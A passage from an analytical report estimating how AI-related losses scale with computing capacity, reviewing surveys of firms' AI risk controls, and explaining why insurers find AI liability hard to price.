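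So far attackers seem to be using AI to speed up familiar methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, which found that AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks without replacing existing methods. If so, existing defences still work, as long as firms apply them quickly enough. The experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) also think that well-established security and policy measures can largely control the danger.

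Fraud may be harder to contain because it works by deceiving people. Epoch AI found that US adults recognise images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing.

### More use and less checking

Extra capacity also lets people use existing models more. Risk rises in proportion to use only if, on average, the added uses are as likely to cause losses as the earlier ones and those losses are as large.

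AI use is growing. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. At that rate, the share doubles about every four months, faster than computing capacity. This can't last, because fewer than two and a half more doublings would include every adult. The next poll can't extend the series exactly because the new scale introduced in October stops at "5 or more days", according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

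Much less is known about the harm per use. Someone who starts asking a chatbot for recipes every day adds to total use but hardly to expected losses. A clinic that starts using the same model to summarise patients' records adds much more to expected losses.

Risk can rise faster than use when AI agents do more work than people can check. Suppose a firm's staff can check 100 tasks a day and its agents do 200, leaving 100 unchecked. If the agents' work doubles to 400 tasks, the number left unchecked triples to 300. If there is one serious error in every 100 tasks, and staff catch every error in the tasks they check, the errors that get through rise from one a day to three. For that doubling, *e* is about 1.6 (ln 3 / ln 2). It falls towards 1 as the work grows further, because nearly all of the work is then unchecked.

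More computing capacity means more risk only if checking doesn't keep up with the work and the unchecked errors matter. There is good evidence that the work can grow very fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. No staff of reviewers can grow that fast. But automatic tests can check some code, and a failed experiment inside a laboratory doesn't harm customers. These researchers are also among the heaviest users of coding agents, so their usage is a poor guide to an ordinary firm's.

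### Shared suppliers

Accumulation risk rises when more firms rent AI from the same few suppliers. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists two examples from November. A breach at Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. Attackers also compromised the supply chain of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different AI models.

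These cases show that this can happen, but they don't link it to the number of chips. The risk depends on how the market divides capacity among suppliers. If capacity doubles and the number of equally large suppliers doubles with it, a failure at one supplier affects no more capacity than before. The risk could also grow without any new chips, if thousands of firms adopted the same connecting software.

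### Buildings and equipment

Physical property is most directly tied to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, slightly less than Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. If the chance of losing a given dollar's worth of property to fire or flood stays the same, expected losses rise in proportion to the value of the property.

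That value grows more slowly than computing capacity. With capacity additions growing 2.5-fold a year and the spending on them about 1.9-fold,

*e* = ln 1.9 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.7

Of the five routes, this one gives the firmest estimate of *e*. It still depends on the assumption about fires and floods, which could be wrong in either direction. New campuses may have better fire protection than older data centres, or developers may build more of them where storms are common. The estimate applies to those who own, finance or insure data centres, not to a retailer that only rents an AI model.

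### Why capacity can be a poor guide

The same chips can do more work each year, which capacity figures don't measure. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

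A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore buy 13 times as much AI work of a given quality after one year, even if the world had added no chips. If total spending on AI work also grew 1.9-fold that year, the amount of such work would grow about 25-fold, doubling every 2.6 months. This growth rate is close to an upper limit, because users spend much of the saving on better models rather than more of the same work.

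The figure of 13 is an average over a wide range. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The slower rate is probably more relevant to common frauds, because models have been able to write convincing phishing emails for years. Other researchers' estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual declines of 3.23-fold on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another. It also cites a study in which prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

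Dangerous abilities can also spread to hardware that the capacity figures leave out. According to Epoch AI, the best openly published models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. In hacking, the best open models, including those too large for a home computer, are six to seven months behind. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheap, efficient models, which an attacker can afford to run in large numbers.

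Risk may grow more slowly than capacity for other reasons too. Some chips sit idle awaiting installation. Developers use others for research, and an abandoned training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks without exposing any customer to an error. Safeguards also improve, which lowers *k*. Anthropic says that one programme, Project Glasswing, has found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities, many of which will never harm anyone if the software's owners repair them in time.

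### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason to expect a low *e*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years, so patients will not benefit as quickly as the discoveries are made.

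Losses from a firm's own use of AI should be delayed in the same way. A bank can't lose money through an AI lending system until it has bought one, connected it to its records and let it approve loans. If those steps take two years, doubling the world's computing capacity in the meantime doesn't increase the bank's exposure to bad AI loans. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people. A single error in those fields could also be very expensive.

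The argument is less convincing for losses that other people inflict on a firm. Criminals can try a new model without approval from a procurement committee or a regulator. Employees can also start using a chatbot long before their employer has a policy on it, and the rise in near-daily use shows how quickly individuals can change their habits.

Slow institutions can also increase risk, since an organisation that takes two years to adopt an AI system may take just as long to improve its defences. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks. Their argument supports a low *e* for a firm's own AI projects, at least for now, but not for attacks on the firm.

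### Attacks, losses and lawsuits

The available counts of attacks and losses have risen much more slowly than computing capacity. If risk had grown as fast as capacity, those counts should have risen several-fold by now.

Organisations worldwide faced an average of 1,968 cyber attacks a week in 2025, 70 percent more than in 2023, according to OECD's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026). Over those two years the recorded stock of AI chips grew about 12.5-fold, from 1.6 million to 20 million H100-equivalents. Solving the formula for *e*, with *k* held constant, gives

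*e* = ln 1.7 / ln 12.5 ≈ 0.2

Cybercrime losses also imply an *e* of about 0.2. Americans reported about $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, while the stock of chips tripled.

Even this may be too high, because cybercrime was growing long before companies sold AI chatbots. FIR Risk Advisory's *150,000 Incidents Prove Time Is the Variable That Matters* summarises a study of incidents between 2008 and 2024 by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Over 15 years, incidents became six times as frequent and losses grew 15-fold, or about 13 and 20 percent a year. If reported losses would have grown 20 percent in 2025 anyway, AI and everything else new that year added only about 5 percent, and *e* falls to 0.05. The same adjustment lowers the figure for attacks to about 0.1. The comparison is rough because Cyentia studied organisations, while most of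 the FBI's complaints come from individuals.

Changes in reporting could easily produce differences of this size. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) cites two surveys showing that few scam victims go to the police or the federal government. In one, by Gallup, about one in ten adults said a scammer had deceived someone in their household in the past year. That suggests roughly 13 million households, whereas the FBI received about a million complaints of all kinds. If the share of victims who complain rose from 8 to 10 percent, complaints would rise by a quarter without any additional crime.

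Counts of AI-related harm are even less suitable for measuring growth. The FBI first reported AI-related complaints as a separate category for 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with. It received about 22,000 that year, with losses of nearly $900 million, or around 4 percent of all reported losses. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share could be much higher.

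The OECD page on cyber attacks comes from a monitor that sorts news events into AI incidents and hazards. The monitor treats a worldwide increase in attacks as one event, so a count of its entries would give that increase the same weight as a single chatbot's mistake. The count would also rise whenever journalists wrote more about AI. The page's statement that AI drove the increase is part of a machine-written summary, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

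Such comparisons can easily mislead. The growth in lawsuits over the use of copyrighted works in generative AI can be made to match the growth in chips, but only by coincidence. The suits mainly concern which works developers copied to train their models, and that doesn't depend on how many chips they own. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who started the first such suits in the US, put their number at 142 in September 2026. Counting from a single suit at the end of 2022, that is 142-fold growth. On the nine-month trend, the recorded stock of chips grew about 140-fold over the same period, which would make *e* almost exactly 1. But both counts start near zero, and starting with five suits would lower *e* to 0.7.

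### What the polls could detect

Data for 2025 can't show the effects of models released in 2026. The best evidence on those models comes from two polls of US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. The first was in June, around the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the second was in September. Falkman Olsson and Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (2026), report no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

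How much we can learn from this depends on the size of the polls. Epoch AI's October poll on AI use had 2,015 respondents, but weighting the answers to match the population makes a poll somewhat less precise than its size suggests. Suppose each cyber poll was as precise as a simple random sample of 1,500 people, and 10 percent of adults reported an incident in June. At the 90 percent confidence level Epoch AI uses for its October poll, the pollsters would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise only if the true share had reached about 13 percent by September.

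If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it grew by about 27 percent between the two polls. If risk grew as fast as capacity (*e* = 1), the share of adults with an incident would have risen to 12.7 percent, and the polls would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the rise. With an *e* of 0.2, the share would have risen to only 10.5 percent, and the chance of detecting the rise would have been about one in nine. The result is moderate evidence against risk growing as fast as capacity, but it can't distinguish slow growth from none. If the polls asked about the past year, the test would be even weaker, because nine of the twelve months each covered would be the same.

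Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17 percent of US adults had ever lost money to a scam, while about nine in ten had encountered an attack or attempted scam. If attempts doubled among people who already encounter them daily, the second figure would not change. Comparisons over time are useful only when surveys use the same question each time, and even then a yes-or-no question doesn't record whether somebody lost $50 or $50,000.

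Polls of individuals also miss most losses to firms. If criminals shut down a manufacturer for a month, its owners and insurers could lose hundreds of millions of dollars without any respondent having an incident to report. A poll about cyber incidents would also not count losses from an AI model that gave customers wrong advice.

The one figure that suggests a sharp rise in 2026 is hard to trust. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a social-media post that credits "Rand Group" with an estimate that incidents rose from an annual rate of 3,500 to almost 10,000. The article doesn't define an incident or explain how the estimate was made. The claim could be true of firms even if the polls are right about individuals, but it needs better evidence.

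### How large is *e*?

The table applies the formula to each measure that has a usable growth rate. The first two rows measure attacks and losses. The other rows measure property, use and vulnerabilities, which can lead to losses.

| Measure | Period | Growth | Growth in capacity | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks per organisation | 2023 to 2025 | 1.7-fold | 12.5-fold | 0.2 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | 2024 to 2025 | 1.26-fold | 3-fold | 0.2 |
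| Spending on new AI capacity | One year on the nine-month trend | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.7 |
| US adults using AI at least six days a week | March to August 2026 | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.2 |
| Severe vulnerabilities published in a month | April to July 2026 | 5-fold | 1.3-fold | About 7 |

An *e* of 7 is unsuitable for planning. Capacity grew by about a quarter between April and July, while the vulnerability count grew fivefold because much better models arrived and people used them to search for flaws. The formula assumes a smooth relationship between the two, so it attributes the whole jump to the modest increase in capacity. A forecast based on computing capacity would miss a similar jump in losses.

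For cybercrime, the data through 2025 support an *e* between about 0.05 and 0.2, where the lower figure allows for growth that was already under way. If capacity doubled every nine months, losses would double in a little under four years at an *e* of 0.2. For data-centre property, 0.7 is a reasonable estimate, and the value at risk would double about every 13 months. No series of claims or incidents is good enough to estimate *e* for losses from firms' own AI systems. A firm can gauge this risk better by counting its own agents' tasks, the share that somebody checks and the errors that reach customers, because these affect its losses more directly than the world's stock of chips.

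## Are firms' risk controls falling behind?

Many firms use AI without basic controls, according to surveys from 2025 and 2026. It is less clear whether the controls are falling further behind, because most sponsors asked their questions only once and the few that repeated a question found conflicting trends.

### Gallagher's survey

Gallagher, the insurance broker that owns Gallagher Re, has surveyed businesses about AI every year since 2023. For the latest survey, the polling company Opinium questioned 1,250 business leaders in November and December 2025 (Gallagher, 2026). Of these, 63 percent said their firm had introduced AI in at least part of its operations, up from 45 percent a year earlier.

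Controls were less common. Gallagher's *AI risk mitigation strategies* lists nine measures, each taken by between 43 and 56 percent of firms. The most common was telling employees about the firm's AI strategy, which is barely a control. Half had assessed and reduced security vulnerabilities, 47 percent had extended their risk management to cover AI, for example through audits or insurance, and 43 percent had a plan for responding to an AI incident.

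Gallagher's publications give different figures for the share of firms with a formal framework for managing AI risk. The main report gives "less than half", and a Gallagher (2026) infographic gives 46 percent for risk management processes. But Gallagher's *Two-thirds of organizations invest in AI training as adoption accelerates* (2026), a March press release, reports that 43 percent of firms had yet to introduce a framework, which would mean that 57 percent had one. In the list of nine measures, 43 percent is the share of firms that *have* an incident response plan, so the two results may have been mixed up in the release.

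If the infographic means that 57 percent of all firms have a framework, as few as 6 percent could be using AI without one (63 − 57). But it could also mean that only 46 percent of the firms using AI have a framework, in which case 34 percent of all firms use AI without one (0.54 × 63).

Gallagher (2026) also found that 93 percent of businesses believed they understood AI risks quite well or very well, up from 77 percent in 2024, but nobody tested that belief. In the same survey, 46 percent said they had appointed an AI ethics officer, a surprisingly high share for a sample that includes organisations of all sizes. Some respondents may have counted a manager who had taken on the role as an extra duty.

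### The 52 percent figure

In October 2026, The Business Index's newsletter article *AI Is Moving Faster Than Company Governance Was Built to Handle* (2026) reported that 52 percent of firms "haven't integrated their risk capabilities". The figure almost certainly comes from KPMG (2025), which gives the same number in nearly the same words. KPMG, which sells audits and consulting, surveyed 208 executives at large US companies in November 2024. The result was almost two years old when the newsletter used it as evidence about AI, and it describes how companies organise risk management in general.

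KPMG's finding that 52 percent of companies lacked a central structure for managing risk and resilience (the ability to recover from disruptions) sounds worse than it is. Of all the companies surveyed, 36 percent had a decentralised structure that coordinated across most of the company's functions, and only about 16 percent had limited coordination or none. With 208 respondents, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the survey also can't establish that a majority of large companies lacked a central structure.

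### Surveys by universities and professional bodies

North Carolina State University's Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Initiative studies how organisations manage all their risks together. In autumn 2025, it and AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' association, surveyed 1,735 executives in eight regions of the world (NC State ERM Initiative, *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, 2026). They concluded that most organisations remain unprepared for AI's operational and risk implications (AICPA & CIMA, *Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap*, 2026). Both sponsors could gain from worrying firms, since the university runs executive workshops on risk and many accountants sell advice, but they have less to gain than brokers and consultants do.

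ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026. According to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*, 56 percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, and only 36 percent of organisations required human approval for most AI-generated actions. Some of the 56 percent may work at firms where a colleague does know. Timing a shutdown in a drill would show much more reliably how quickly a firm could halt a system. The low approval figure isn't necessarily a failing either, because many AI-generated actions are too trivial to need approval.

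These sponsors found the same broad weakness that the brokers and consultants found, so the sellers' commercial interests don't fully explain their results.

### What the percentages measure

Other companies have asked whether firms have some form of AI governance. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) draws on the consultancy's survey of chief executives. BriefGlance's *47% of Large Enterprises Lack Visibility Into Employee AI Use* summarises a poll by Protiviti, another consultancy. Sedgwick, which handles insurance claims, surveyed executives at Fortune 500 companies for a forecast covered in Risk & Insurance's *Companies Build AI Oversight but Struggle With Operational Readiness* (2025). EY (2026), which sells audits and consulting, announced in September that controls were not keeping pace with AI deployment. Neely's *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026)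 gives the detailed results.

| Survey | Who answered | What their firms had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protiviti, in BriefGlance | 345 executives, directors and IT leaders, February 2026 | A formal AI governance framework | 40% |
| PwC | Chief executives, reported in April 2026 | A formalised approach to AI risk | 51% |
| Gallagher | 1,250 business leaders, late 2025 | New or updated AI policies or standards | 54% |
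| Sedgwick, in Risk & Insurance | Fortune 500 executives, reported in December 2025 | A cross-functional AI oversight committee | 70% |
| EY, in Neely | 202 decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion, reported in September 2026 | A formal AI governance policy | 98% |

The results range from 40 to 98 percent largely because the questions and the firms differed. The sharp drop in the results between December and February, and the rise to almost universal AI governance by September, are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

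Survey results also depend on whom the sponsor chooses to ask within a firm. In Protiviti's poll, 45 percent of IT leaders saw AI as a significant cyber risk, but only 30 percent of executives did.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87 percent of 3,600 decision-makers surveyed pointed to a gap in how their firms approve and control AI. Even a careful manager at a well-run firm could easily agree, so the question was almost certain to produce a worrying result. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells audit software, reported that 91 percent of nearly 2,000 professionals were at an early stage of integrating their assurance work, meaning the checks on whether controls function. It collected the answers during its own webinar on how to build an integrated system, which people who already had one had little reason to attend.

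EY's survey is more informative because it also covered what had happened at the companies. A policy is evidently a poor measure of control, since 98 percent had one but 26 percent could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems. Forty-seven percent said somebody had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline, and 36 percent had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. The sample is small and these are still the respondents' own accounts, but executives have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents.

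According to EY, 92 percent of companies that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews led them to change deployment decisions. This is EY's most encouraging result, but it needs more caution because EY sells such reviews and companies may have reviewed only the deployments that already worried them.

### Is the gap widening?

Showing that controls are falling behind requires asking comparable firms the same question over several years. The longest suitable series is *The State of Risk Oversight*, which AICPA & CIMA and North Carolina State University have published for 17 years. The series covers all kinds of risk, and each year the publishers ask executives how mature their organisation's risk oversight is.

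The share of respondents who describe their organization's risk management as mature or robust has been roughly flat since 2022. It was 29 percent that year, according to Security Magazine (2022), and the same in AICPA & CIMA's *Risk Management Processes in U.S. Organizations Continue to be Outpaced* (2023). AICPA & CIMA (2024) reported 30 percent. The share was 32 percent in AICPA & CIMA's *U.S. Organizations Overlook Risk Management as a Strategic Priority* (2025) and 30 percent in its *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026). These differences are smaller than the latest survey's margin of error, which is about 5 points with 331 respondents.

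Over the same period, most respondents said that the volume and complexity of risks had grown in the previous five years. The share was 65 percent from 2022 to 2024 and 61 percent in 2025, and Journal of Accountancy's *Risk response often doesn’t match the threat or the opportunity* gives 69 percent for 2026. If oversight stayed flat while risks grew, the gap between them would widen, and this is the best evidence that controls are falling behind. But the standard for "mature" oversight changes over time. An organisation that calls its oversight mature in 2026 may do much more than one that said so in 2022, and the survey would show no improvement.

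*Global Risk Landscape 2026* (2026), from the accounting and advisory firm BDO, shows a steeper decline. The share of business leaders who call their risk management "very proactive" has dropped from as high as 29 percent to below 10 percent since 2023. Leaders have probably become harder to satisfy as crises have come faster, because a real change in controls would mean that most of the proactive firms had dismantled what they had built.

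By contrast, the one series about a specific AI control shows improvement. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64 percent of respondents said their organisation had a process "to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them", up from 37 percent in 2025. The 2026 survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, according to AB magazine, so chance alone can't explain the 27-point rise, though a change in who answered could explain part of it. The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that would have had more reason to emphasise a decline.

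The share of organisations with this check grew 1.7-fold in a year, while the share of firms using AI grew 1.4-fold in Gallagher's survey. The samples differ, but the comparison doesn't suggest that this control is falling behind adoption. It also doesn't measure the quality of the checks. According to the World Economic Forum, the 64 percent is made up of 40 percent of organisations that review their tools periodically and 24 percent that check a tool only once. A single check can't catch a flaw that the supplier introduces in a later version.

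### Doubling times and management cycles

People who cite the doubling time of computing capacity usually contrast it with the slow pace of corporate management. Security controls are one example. *Most organizations need six months or longer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 8,000 security professionals by Cisco, which sells security products. Most respondents' organisations needed at least six months to roll out a new control.

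Other cycles are longer. Companies usually have their accounts audited once a year, and many review their risk register as often. Supplier contracts commonly run for a year or more. A firm can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certificates for this kind of standard normally last three years, with a smaller audit in each year between.

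| Cycle | Months | Growth in capacity, doubling every 7 months | Growth in capacity, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between quarterly board meetings | 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Rollout of a security control | 6 | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Annual audit or risk review | 12 | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Two-year supplier contract | 24 | 10.8-fold | 6.3-fold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | 36 | 35-fold | 16-fold |

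The figure in the last row is probably too high, since growth in capacity is likely to slow within three years. In the slowing case described earlier, it would be eightfold.

Controls can change during a long cycle. A certified firm must keep reviewing and improving its AI management between audits, so it may revise its controls many times before the certificate expires. A contract is more rigid. Suppose a retailer expects errors by its AI model to cost $500,000 a year, and the supplier accepts liability for up to $1 million a year. If the expected losses grew as fast as computing capacity on the nine-month trend, they would reach about $3.2 million a year by the end of a two-year contract, and the supplier would cover less than a third. If they only doubled, to $1 million, the supplier would still cover them all.

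### The firm's own use of AI

The retailer's losses depend on how much it uses AI, and the world's stock of chips is a poor measure of that. Gallagher's *Progression of global AI adoption in businesses* reports that the share of firms using AI in at least part of their operations rose from 34 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, a 1.9-fold increase. Installed computing capacity grew about 12.5-fold over the same two years.

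The comparison understates the growth in use, because it counts a firm with one chatbot the same as a firm with a thousand agents. Use within a firm can also grow faster than capacity. A quarterly review would be too slow for a team like OpenAI's researchers, whose use doubles every month, but an annual one may be enough for a firm that uses AI only to draft letters.

Even fast growth in use doesn't always require new controls. Suppose the retailer's model wrongly grants a refund in one conversation out of 100, and a control caps each refund at $50. With 10,000 conversations a month, wrongful refunds cost at most $5,000. With 100,000, they cost up to $50,000, so the maximum loss grows in proportion to the business. The retailer could add a second rule that stops automatic refunds once the month's total reaches $10,000. Monthly losses could then never exceed $10,000, however many customers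 the model served, and the retailer wouldn't have to rewrite either rule.

Controls that depend on people are harder to expand. In a benchmarking exercise by the trade publication Risk.net, most risk departments reported flat or falling headcount even as they took on new threats such as AI (Santos, 2026, *ERM’s influence is growing as its ranks are shrinking*). Software could take over some of their work, so headcount alone doesn't prove that oversight is weakening.

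Firms need new controls when AI starts doing a new kind of work. For example, a cap on refunds won't stop orders from going to the wrong address if an update lets the model change delivery addresses. Lenin Lopez of Gallagher therefore advises firms to re-evaluate their controls every time a supplier updates a model. An annual review is not enough if updates come every few months.

EY's survey suggests that many companies' risk controls are lagging behind their use of AI. About 91 percent were testing or deploying AI agents, but roughly half of those had not updated their governance to cover agents' risks. This is better evidence of a lag than any doubling time, because the survey covers both how companies' use of AI changed and how the same companies responded.

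Firms may catch up as they gain experience with AI. Only 20 percent of organisations still experimenting with AI felt confident about managing its risks, according to KPMG research reported in Cybersecurity Dive, and confidence was higher where AI programmes were more mature. That could mean controls improve with use, only confident firms expand their use, or people get used to a risk. KPMG (2026) also found that organisations with proactive AI governance had better business performance, though only 24 percent of organisations had built such governance into their strategy. This link doesn't show that governance caused the better performance, because successful companies can more easily afford good governance.

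### What firms and governments are doing

Some large companies now treat AI as a separate risk. *AI won't stay in its risk category* (Raman Jones, 2026) reports that JP Morgan listed AI as a standalone risk factor for the first time in its 10-K, the annual report US public companies file with the securities regulator. Such an entry warns investors that AI could hurt the business and gives the company some legal protection if it does, so lawyers may recommend it whether or not the company's risk controls have changed.

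More organisations are also appointing chief risk officers and setting up risk committees, according to AICPA & CIMA. These changes make somebody responsible for acting between annual reviews. Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay further. For example, software could alert the retailer within minutes if its model began granting twice as many refunds as usual. The periodic reviews that 40 percent of organisations reported to the World Economic Forum are a step towards continuous monitoring. But a firm can monitor only the systems it knows about, and a quarter of the large companies in EY's survey could not find unauthorised agents.

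The US government has set shorter deadlines for the companies that supply AI. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, it grows by only about a quarter between the signing and the end of the year.

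Completing an audit takes much longer than hiring an auditor. The auditors will also have to check the companies' internal controls against minimum standards that are not due until 31 January 2027, about a month after they start work. Audits that find flaws in widely used models could protect thousands of customers at once. But they won't examine how a bank uses a model to approve loans, so the bank will still need its own controls.

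## Why is AI liability hard for insurers to price?

A bank that can't remove all the risk from its AI lending system can pay an insurer to take on some of the rest. Much of that risk is liability, because the bank may owe money to people the system harms, such as applicants it wrongly turns down. Liability insurance pays what the bank owes, up to a limit, and usually its legal defense costs as well. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate future claims, normally starting from past ones.

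### From past claims to a premium

Suppose an insurer covered a group of retailers whose AI models held 100 million conversations with customers last year, and paid $2 million in claims, an average of 2 cents per conversation. A new retailer expects its model to hold 5 million conversations next year, so the insurer expects to pay it $100,000 in claims. If expenses and a margin for error take up 35 percent of each premium, the premium is $100,000 / 0.65, or about $154,000.

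This calculation needs the cost per conversation and the number of conversations, and both can change after the insurer sets the price. A new version of the model might make half as many mistakes, or it might start changing delivery addresses, which could lead to claims that last year's figures don't include. The retailer might also move from a small trial to answering every customer with AI. Many liability premiums depend on a firm's revenue or payroll, so the insurer might not collect anything more for the extra conversations.

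*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of how fast AI incidents and AI use are growing. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, and his co-authors include staff of insurers, universities and AI developers. AIUC's index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of AI use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the two years.

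If the retailers' claims followed the same pattern, the cost per conversation would fall from 2 cents to 0.4 cents in two years, and an insurer still using the old figure would charge five times too much. But Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. An early case was about a refund policy a chatbot invented, while recent ones include lawsuits over deaths. If the average claim became five times as expensive, the two changes would cancel out. The incident data are too noisy for strong conclusions, so an insurer can't be sure whether to raise or lower its price per conversation.

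### Growth during the policy year

Growth in use causes a shortfall even if the cost per conversation stays the same, because insurers usually set the premium at the start of a one-year policy. Suppose exposure is 1 at the start of the year and grows at a constant rate to *g* at the end. Its average over the year is

(*g* − 1) / ln *g*

With a nine-month doubling time, *g* is 2.52 and the average is 1.6. An insurer that based the premium on the starting exposure would collect about 61 percent of what it needed. The table gives the average for different values of *e*, the exponent that links losses to computing capacity.

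| How losses grow | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to capacity (*e* = 1) | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| With the square root of capacity (*e* = 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| As slowly as recent cybercrime figures suggest (*e* = 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This is arithmetic, not a model of losses, because a firm's use of AI needn't follow the world's stock of chips.

Insurers can also remove much of the shortfall by adjusting premiums to the usage that customers report. The retailer would pay a deposit for 5 million conversations and, if it reported 8.2 million at the end of the year, pay for the other 3.2 million at the same rate. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from the companies that supply the models rather than rely on the customer's word. The adjustment accounts for the number of conversations but not for changes in the average cost of claims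 per conversation. If the supplier released a faulty update in March, the premium could still be too low.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, applies them to generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or computer code.

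| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Errors can be systematic, and few firms can test for this |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | One failure could spread across an industry |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Lawsuits and fines can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There are few records, and uses differ widely |
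| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check a firm's AI and its controls |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers costs and customers can afford it | A large margin for uncertainty may deter small firms |
| Acceptable limits | The maximum payout is enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
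| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of the criteria for insurability and has trouble meeting five more. The paper's main discussion lists the three as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss. The paper recommends independent checks on AI systems, which its sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, promotes.

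The count is a judgement, and Jia and colleagues call their assessment "inherently subjective". They expect that in the medium term claims will become frequent enough to analyse. They consider traditional AI, which makes predictions or sorts data into categories, relatively insurable. A bank's credit-scoring model may therefore be easier to insure than its chatbot.

The evidence on average loss is weaker than it looks. CSIS gives a range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes both losses to AI confidently generating false content, but the copyright case was about books that Anthropic had copied. An insurer would price chatbot errors and copyright suits separately.

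Information asymmetry is a more serious problem. Suppose a careful retailer can expect $10,000 in claims a year and a careless one $50,000, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges each $30,000. The careful retailer may decide this is too much and leave. The insurer would then collect $30,000 from the careless one and expect to pay out $50,000. This is called adverse selection. A firm may also take less care once it has insurance, which is called moral hazard.

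Insurers could reduce both problems by asking customers more about how they use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 market participants and found that insurers collected little data on customers' AI use before agreeing to cover them.

### What businesses want to buy

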